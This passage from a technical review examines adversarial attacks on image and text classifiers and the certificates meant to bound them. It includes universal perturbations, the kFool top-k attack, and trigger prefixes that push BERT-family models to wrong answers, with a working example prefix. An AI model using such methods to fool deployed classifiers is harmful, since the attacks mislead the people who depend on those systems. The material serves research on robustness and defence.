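Tuning a pattern on one model can make it less effective on another. The pattern tuned on MobileNetV2 fooled InceptionV3 ten percentage points less often than a random pattern did. On VGG-19, the tuned pattern beat the 63% fooling rate at which the singular-vector attack had levelled off, but it required many queries to the target model. Tursynbek and colleagues reported results after 250 and 500 queries. If each query measures the fooling rate on all 512 images, 500 queries require 256,000 labels. The tuned patterns' high fooling rates are also weak evidence for the theory, because the algorithm could choose any weights, and the random patterns are better evidence.

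Tsuzuku and Sato had already explained universal perturbations through convolutions in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019). A convolution changes a wave's height and phase but not its frequency. They proved that for stacked convolutions without ReLUs, with the image's edges wrapped around, the direction the network stretches most in the 2-norm is a single wave, with its own strength in each colour channel. This still holds with skip connections, but the proof does not cover max-pooling.

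Their single Fourier attack adds one such wave to every image. The attacker chooses only two whole numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequencies, and can find them by trying waves and checking the predicted labels. One wave fooled four ImageNet networks on 35% to 50% of images at an infinity-norm of 10, and keeping only its signs raised this to between 40% and 53%. Random noise of the same size fooled them on 8% to 12%. Tsuzuku and Sato also trained networks without convolutions on smaller datasets. These mostly lacked such sensitive frequencies, so convolution is probably the cause of the sensitivity.

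Many of the tuned Turing patterns are nearly single waves. When Tursynbek and colleagues kept only the strongest frequencies, the fooling rate on VGG-19 stayed near 78%. The same filtering visibly changed one of the patterns for InceptionV3, so the automaton can also produce patterns that are not nearly single waves.

Tursynbek and colleagues also reported beating the Fourier attack by 81% to 53% on VGG-16 with far fewer parameters. They counted the Fourier attack as having 150,528 parameters, one for each pixel value, but it searches over only two. The comparison of rates is also not quite fair, because Tsuzuku and Sato used the same wave on all four networks. Tursynbek and colleagues attribute the 81% to a two-parameter pattern, but this is hard to reconcile with their other experiments, in which tuning the rectangle and starting pattern never gave a rate above 57%.

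### Certificates against random noise

Oseledets suggested to Skoltech that the simplest defence would be to train networks on images with such patterns added. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that similar training left networks vulnerable to new perturbations. A certificate offers more than such training because it is a proven bound on when, or how often, a model's answer can change under a specified kind of perturbation.

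Oseledets worked on certificates with researchers at MIT and IBM. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PROVEN*, started from the margin $g$, the network's score for its predicted label minus its score for a rival label. The answer cannot switch to the rival while $g$ is positive. Existing methods could already find a linear function that stays below the margin for every perturbation $\eta$ that changes no input value by more than $\epsilon$:

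$$g(x + \eta) \geq \mu + \sum_i A_i \eta_i.$$

In the worst case, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the perturbation lowers this bound by $\epsilon \sum_i |A_i|$, so the label is safe as long as that amount is below $\mu$. Weng and colleagues asked how often random noise would do harm. If the $\eta_i$ are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than $\epsilon$, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its average, gives

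$$P(g \leq 0) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\epsilon^2 \sum_i A_i^2}\right).$$

Suppose that $\mu$ is 1 and each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has a coefficient of 0.01. The worst-case limit is 1/7.84, or about 0.13 per pixel. If a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, Hoeffding's inequality allows random noise of up to about 0.83 per pixel, because random changes mostly cancel.

The same example shows that such a guarantee offers little protection against an attacker. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the chance that random noise changes the label is below 1 in 100 billion. But if the margin is linear, an attacker who moves every pixel by 0.5 in the harmful direction lowers the margin from 1 to −2.92 and always changes the label.

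In real networks the gain is usually much smaller than in this example. Weng and colleagues reported these limits on $\epsilon$, some of them for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% confidence | 5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 neurons, ReLU | 0.02236 | 0.03828 | 0.04009 |
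| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons, ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 neurons, ReLU | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |
| TinyImageNet, 7-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 0.07370 |

At 99.99% confidence, the limit grew by a factor of 3.5 in the best case and hardly at all in the worst. The gains are limited because the linear function holds only for the chosen $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ leaves more neurons that could be either on or off, and the function has to allow for both, so it falls further below the true margin. As the last column shows, accepting a confidence of only 5% barely raises the limit in the larger ReLU networks, so the loose linear bounds must be keeping it low. Weng and colleagues also suspected that looser bounds, along with higher variance, shrink the gains in deeper networks.

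Random noise can work as an attack if the attacker can try many times, and a certificate at 99.99% still allows one failure in every 10,000 draws. Weng and colleagues used up to 300,000 noise samples to change the labels that one small MNIST network gave to 99% of test images at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

### Certificates for rotations, shifts and brightness

PROVEN covers noise added to pixels and needs the network's weights. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for other changes, such as rotating, shifting or brightening an image. The method uses only the network's output probabilities.

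Let $d$ be half the gap between the two highest probabilities. If a network gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, $d$ is 0.25. As long as a transformation moves every probability by less than 0.25, "cat" stays above 0.45 and "dog" stays below it, so the label cannot change. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any class's probability under a random transformation. The chance of a new label is then at most $P(Z \geq d)$, and the Chernoff–Cramér bound limits this for any positive $t$:

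$$P(Z \geq d) \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}.$$

If $Z$ never exceeds 0.05, for example, $t = 100$ gives a bound of about 2 in a billion. In practice nobody knows the expected value, so CC-Cert estimates it:

1. Apply 200 random transformations to the image and record $Z$ for each.
2. Average $e^{tZ}$, divide by $e^{td}$, and keep the smallest result over 500 values of $t$.
3. Repeat this 30 times, take the largest of the 30 results, and divide it by 0.9 to make it slightly more cautious.

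Pautov and colleagues tested 500 images in each experiment. They compared the share that the network labelled correctly under every transformation on a grid with the share that it labelled correctly and CC-Cert certified:

| Images and transformation | Training | Correct on whole grid | Certified, failure below 1 in 10,000 | Certified, failure below 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | ordinary | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
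| CIFAR-10, shift up to 20% | ordinary | 40.4% | 35.2% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | ordinary | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast ±40% | ordinary | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | ordinary | 18.8% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | on transformed images | 98.0% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, shift up to 30% | on transformed images | 39.6% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

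The certified share is usually slightly below the empirical one, with contrast as the main exception. Training on rotated digits greatly improved results on MNIST, but similar training on CIFAR-10 lowered the certified share for rotation from 71.0% to 67.4%.

The certificates depend on an assumption about rare events. Let $C$ be the coefficient of variation of $e^{tZ}$, its standard deviation divided by its mean. The theorem behind CC-Cert limits the chance that the estimate falls below the true Chernoff–Cramér bound to

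$$\left(1 + \frac{2}{C^2}\right)^{-30}.$$

Pautov and colleagues assumed that $C$ is about 1, which makes this chance about 5 in $10^{15}$. If $C$ is 10, the chance is about 0.55, so the guarantee is nearly useless. $C$ grows with $t$, and very small failure rates require a large $t$, so the assumption is least reliable for the strongest certificates. The theorem also treats $t$ as fixed, but the algorithm picks the $t$ that gives the lowest estimate for each sample.

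If 1 rotation in 10,000 changes an image's label, CC-Cert, which draws 6,000 rotations in all, will miss every harmful one more than half the time. When it misses them all and the other rotations barely change the predicted probabilities, it will give a failure rate far below the true one. Without any assumption about rare events, 6,000 draws with no failure can only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,000.

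A CIFAR-10 result from Pautov and colleagues hints at this problem. When they changed scale and brightness together, with ordinary training, CC-Cert certified 10.4% of images at a threshold of 1 in 10 billion, but only 10.2% withstood every transformation on the grid. If both figures describe the same 500 images, at least one certified image failed on the grid. Either the harmful transformations make up a tiny part of the allowed range, or the certificate understated the chance of failure.

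Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only transformations drawn at random. An adversary who can choose the angle will look for one that makes the model fail, however rare such angles are. Pautov and colleagues left the worst case to future work.

### The end of the MIT partnership

The MIT Skoltech Program partially supported the work on PROVEN. In *Responding to the tragedy in Ukraine*, MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, traced the program to 2011, when MIT began helping to develop Skoltech at the Russian government's invitation and in consultation with the US State Department. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and MIT said it notified Skoltech the next day that it was ending the program. Reif wrote that the decision came "with considerable sadness" but that the Russian government's actions had made the choice clear. Skoltech told Interfax (2022) that the two institutions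 had nine joint projects under way, each planned to run for three years from mid-2020.

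## Attacks on ranked answers, text and small sets of pixels (2022–2026)

Many image-recognition services return a ranked list of likely labels. An ordinary adversarial example does little harm there, because it often only moves the right label from first place to second. *Geometry-Inspired Top-K Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2022) presents an attack that pushes the network's original label out of its top $k$ answers. Aleksandr Petiushko worked at Huawei and Lomonosov Moscow State University, and the other two worked at Skoltech.

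They started from DeepFool, which steps straight towards the nearest decision boundary and may thereby move away from the others. Their version, kFool, takes the directions to the $k$ nearest boundaries, scales each to length 1 and adds them up:

$$w_b = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|_2}.$$

With two boundaries, the sum lies halfway between the two directions, and a small step along it brings the image closer to both boundaries unless the directions are exactly opposite. With three or more, the step can lead away from one of the boundaries, for example when two directions coincide and a third points the opposite way. kFool recomputes the direction after every step, so it may recover. For $k = 5$, it succeeded on 99.8% of ImageNet images, taking 0.68 seconds per image. An optimisation attack took 33 seconds but found perturbations about half as large.

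To make the attack universal, Tursynbek and colleagues replaced DeepFool with kFool in the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They used 10,000 images and an infinity-norm of 10. The new perturbations pushed VGG-16's original label out of the top three on 73.2% of test images, compared with 68.8% for the older algorithm. On MobileNetV2 the figures were 85.5% and 80.3%, and on ResNet-18 they were 67.2% and 66.0%. The gains were modest because ordinary universal perturbations already push the label out of the top three on most images. The new perturbations transferred less well, removing the label from another network's top three on only 15% to 42% of images.

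Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) later brought singular vectors into this line of work. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, they built perturbations for single images by combining singular vectors of a Jacobian. Their attack tries to put chosen labels at the top of the ranking in a chosen order, and they tested it with up to 30 labels.

### Prefixes for text classifiers

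An attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues got around this with universal triggers, short sequences of words that change a model's answer when placed before almost any text. They searched for words that raise the model's loss, while Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, searched for words that disturb a hidden layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets had earlier targeted hidden layers with changes to images. Of the 2023 paper's four researchers, only Oseledets belonged to Skoltech, and he also worked at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. The other three worked at Sber AI Lab, part of the Russian bank Sber, and Olga Tsymboi was also at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

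A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector. Suppose the current prefix is $t_n$ and the attacker considers replacing it with $t$. The Jacobian $J_l$ of layer $l$ predicts the effect, so the objective is nearly the same as for images:

$$\sum_{x} \|J_l(t_n \oplus x)\,(t - t_n)\|_q^q \to \max,$$

where $t_n \oplus x$ is the text $x$ with the prefix in front.

Trying every word in every position would take far too many passes through the network. Tsymboi and colleagues therefore let each position hold a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, with the weights adding up to 1. The objective is convex in these weights, so a linear approximation at any point never exceeds the true value, and the attacker can maximise the approximation instead. The approximation is largest when each position puts all its weight on one word. One gradient per batch is then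 enough to score every word in every position. The algorithm takes the ten highest-scoring words for each position, tries them on the model, and keeps those that change its answers most often.

The researchers attacked BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three language models from 2018 and 2019, that had been fine-tuned for five classification tasks. Prefixes of up to six tokens achieved an average fooling rate of 43.2%. The researchers also modified Wallace and colleagues' method so that, like their own, it needed no correct labels. The modified method reached 43.1%.

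The near tie is weak evidence about which method finds better words. Both methods used the hidden layer or the loss only to select candidates, then made the final choice by fooling rate. Fooling rates also seem to have a ceiling. When two answers are equally common, a prefix that makes the model always give the same answer changes half of its answers. Answers are roughly balanced in two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and there both methods ended between 48% and 53% on every model. In the paraphrase task, about two-thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, and both methods ended between 67% and 71%. The successful prefixes probably forced a single answer, which makes a classifier useless even at a fooling rate of 50%. On the remaining tasks the methods differed, but each was sometimes better.

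The new method takes much more computing time because the attacker has to try 12 layers and six values of $q$, though a single step takes about as long as a step of the older method. Tsymboi and colleagues estimated the full search at 325 GPU hours, compared with 5 for the baseline.

Attacking later layers gave the best results, whereas the attack on images had worked best on early ones. Tsymboi and colleagues attributed this to the extra training that adapts a language model to a task. This training mainly changes the later layers, so those layers should contain any accidental links between words and labels that the model learned from its training data, and an attack on them can exploit those links. In support, the researchers found that many trigger words occur far more often with one label than with the other.

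Some of these links are not accidental, however. The trigger words for BERT on film reviews included "worst", "stupid" and "crap". Adding such words to the start of a review makes it more negative, so a model that changes its answer may be right. The fooling rate still counts that change as a successful attack. Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledged that a prefix can change the correct label but did not measure how often this happens.

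The layerwise method appeared to do better at transfer between models. With three-token prefixes, its fooling rate on a model other than the one attacked was 9.3 percentage points higher on average. It was higher in 14 of 18 combinations of models and tasks, but the gain varied widely by task, from about 18 points for paraphrases to 7 for questions and 2.5 for film reviews. In one example, the prefix "unsuitable improper whether", found by attacking ALBERT, changed 37.5% of BERT's answers about film reviews and 34.7% of RoBERTa's.

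The comparison favoured the new method because it had 12 candidate prefixes and the baseline had only one. Tsymboi and colleagues took the best prefix from each of the 12 layers, tried them all on the target model with validation data, and kept the most successful. The best of 12 attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if neither method is better. The researchers conceded that this extra tuning was crucial and that the comparison could be fairer. One way to make it fairer would be to give the baseline 12 prefixes too, for example by using different starting words.

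The same problem affects their test of transfer between tasks, where the average gain was 7.1 points. They used 256 examples from a public dataset for a similar task to choose the layer, so the attacker needed no data from the target task. They suggested that early or middle layers may suit such transfer because adapting a model to a task changes those layers less.

### Changing a few pixels

A typical universal perturbation for images changes nearly every pixel a little. An attacker could instead change a few pixels a lot and leave most of the picture intact. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, adapted the singular-vector attack to do this. Kseniia Kuvshinova worked at Sber AI Lab and Skoltech, and Tsymboi and Oseledets had the same affiliations as for the text attack.

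They kept the 2018 objective but allowed the perturbation at most $k$ nonzero entries. This adds one operation to each round of the power method. After multiplying by the transpose of the Jacobian, the algorithm keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. If the result is $(0.9, -0.1, -0.7, 0.2)$ and $k = 2$, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. With $p = \infty$, the next step replaces these with their signs, which gives the perturbation $(1, 0, -1, 0)$.

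No other choice of two entries does better in that step, but the whole procedure may still end with a poor set of pixels. To reduce this risk, the algorithm starts with a larger $k$ and lowers it gradually. It can also select square blocks of pixels instead of single ones.

Kuvshinova and colleagues built each perturbation from 256 ImageNet images. They used 5,000 others to choose the layer, $q$ and block size, and tested on the rest of the validation set. Their sparse perturbations changed 5% of the pixels. They ran a similar search over layers and $q$ for the dense version, which is the original 2018 attack. In the table below, ViT and DeiT are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, and the other networks are convolutional.

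| Network | Sparse attack, 5% of pixels | Dense attack | Pixels the sparse attack needs to match the dense one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% | 0.27% |
| ResNet101 | 94.6% | 50.1% | 0.37% |
| WideResNet101 | 94.4% | 36.4% | – |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% | 0.50% |
| InceptionV3 | 85.0% | 27.9% | 0.56% |
| ViT | 52.5% | 26.0% | – |
| DeiT | 43.4% | 31.1% | – |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1% | 34.4% | – |
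| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% | – |

High fooling rates here reflect actual errors. After the attack, ResNet152 mislabelled 94.2% of the images it had previously labelled correctly. For EfficientNetB3 the figure was only 9.7%, so many of its label changes were on images it had already got wrong.

The sparse attack had a much looser limit, though. It could move each chosen pixel across the full range from 0 to 1, while the dense attack could move a pixel by at most 10/255, or about 0.04. If all three colour values of 5% of the pixels change by 1, the root-mean-square change over the whole image is $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. That is nearly six times the dense attack's 0.04. If the algorithm counts each colour value as a separate entry, the figure is about 0.13, still more than three times as large. (Both figures ignore any clipping of pixels that would leave the valid range.)

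In the last column of the table, which allows a better comparison, the sparse attack matched the dense one while changing fewer than 1 in 150 pixels. This is striking if the number of changed pixels is what matters. Measured by the 2-norm, however, these perturbations were 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as the dense ones, or 0.8 to 1.1 times if the algorithm counts colour values separately. The sparse attack is therefore at best about as efficient as the dense one. Its much higher fooling rates at 5% of pixels are probably due more to the strength of the perturbations than to the choice of pixels.

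The transfer results are another reason to think so. The sparse perturbation built on EfficientNetB3 fooled that network on only 15.2% of images, but it fooled ResNet101 on 76.7% and DenseNet161 on 75.8%. Kuvshinova and colleagues observed that the patterns from EfficientNets look rather like white noise. The perturbation built on ViT fooled ResNet101 on 98.3% of images, more than the one built on ResNet101 itself. Some of these networks may fail under almost any scattering of full-strength dots. An experiment with the same number of randomly placed dots would test this, but the main comparison was with dense attacks.

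These figures come from the preprint. In the abstract of the journal version, *Sparse and transferable universal singular vectors attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025) give more prominence to matching the dense attack with under 1% of pixels, and also stress the importance of sparsity for transfer. The preprint's transfer tests cannot separate the effect of sparsity from that of strength, because the sparse perturbations were also much stronger than the dense ones.

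### Filters, layers and the choice of q

A median filter is a simple defence against isolated dots. It replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which normally removes single outliers. With a 3 by 3 window, the fooling rate fell from 15.2% to 9.1% on EfficientNetB3 and from 37.1% to 17.3% on EfficientNetB0, but rose from 89.1% to 95.3% on DenseNet161.

The rise is hard to explain. If dots cover 5% of the pixels at random, the chance that they fill at least five of the nine pixels in a window is about 1 in 30,000, so the filter should remove nearly all of them. The DenseNet161 perturbation consisted of single pixels, which are the easiest for such a filter to remove. Either its dots were heavily clustered or the filter changed many of the labels. Kuvshinova and colleagues attributed the harm from large windows to blurring, and with a 15 by 15 window the fooling rate on EfficientNetB0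 reached 82.3%. Testing the filter on images without the attack would show how many labels change from blurring alone, but they reported results only for attacked images.

Early layers again gave the strongest attacks on images. Kuvshinova and colleagues took this as support for the assumption behind the 2018 method, that a disturbance in an early layer carries through the rest of the network. The first encoder layer worked best on both transformers. On ViT, the dots formed a nearly regular grid along the joins between the patches the model cuts an image into. Placement mattered for this network, since replacing single pixels with 4 by 4 blocks covering the same area reduced the fooling rate from 52.5% to 15.4%. On the three ResNets, the blocks worked slightly better than single pixels.

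The best value of $q$ was 1 on all nine networks, whereas the 2018 attack had worked best with a value near 5. Kuvshinova and colleagues found that lower values also worked better for the dense attack on most networks, so sparsity alone does not explain the change. For text, higher values had worked better.

The power method may explain the result with sparse perturbations. With $q = 1$ it uses only the signs of the layer's responses, so weak and strong responses count equally. When $q$ is large, a few strong responses dominate, and the algorithm may use its limited number of pixels on the small areas that produce them. Consistent with this, Kuvshinova and colleagues found that the dots spread more evenly over the image when $q$ was 1. This explanation doesn't account for the results with dense perturbations or text, and anyone who attacks a new kind of model still has to find $q$ by trial.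 The search over nine networks took 765 GPU hours.

### Tests and related methods elsewhere

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Review* (Avdovic and Ulbrich, 2025), from a project at the Technical University of Darmstadt, compared the singular-vector attack with the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on four newer, fairly small networks. The singular-vector attack did better when very few images were available. With more images, the older algorithm more reliably reached fooling rates above 80%. It worked on all four networks, while the singular-vector attack's success varied greatly between networks and often depended on lengthy tuning.

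Other researchers have since removed the need for images altogether. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, computed the leading singular vector of each layer's own weight matrix, which is fixed once training ends. They then looked for one input perturbation that lines up with these vectors as it passes through the network:

$$\sum_{k} |\langle \delta_k(\xi), v_k \rangle| \to \max,$$

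where $\xi$ is the perturbation, $\delta_k(\xi)$ is the change it causes at the input of layer $k$, and $v_k$ is that layer's singular vector. In place of photographs they used artificial inputs, such as random noise around an average colour.

With an infinity-norm of 10, this attack fooled VGG-16 on 93.4% of images and VGG-19 on 92.3%. The singular-vector attack had reached 52% and 60%, so using real images gave it no advantage here. Yan and Tian appear to have copied those two figures from the 2018 paper. In another table they wrongly assigned the same figures, along with the 44% for ResNet50, to AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. On ResNet152 the newer attack reached 65.5%, below the 84.0% Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had achieved with 10,000 images.

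Yan and Tian also tested an attacker who knows only the first part of a network. With access to half the layers, the attack's success rate fell from 94.0% to 90.0% on AlexNet and from 93.4% to 67.1% on VGG-16. Their abstract says the rate drops by only 4%, which holds for AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not for VGG-16.
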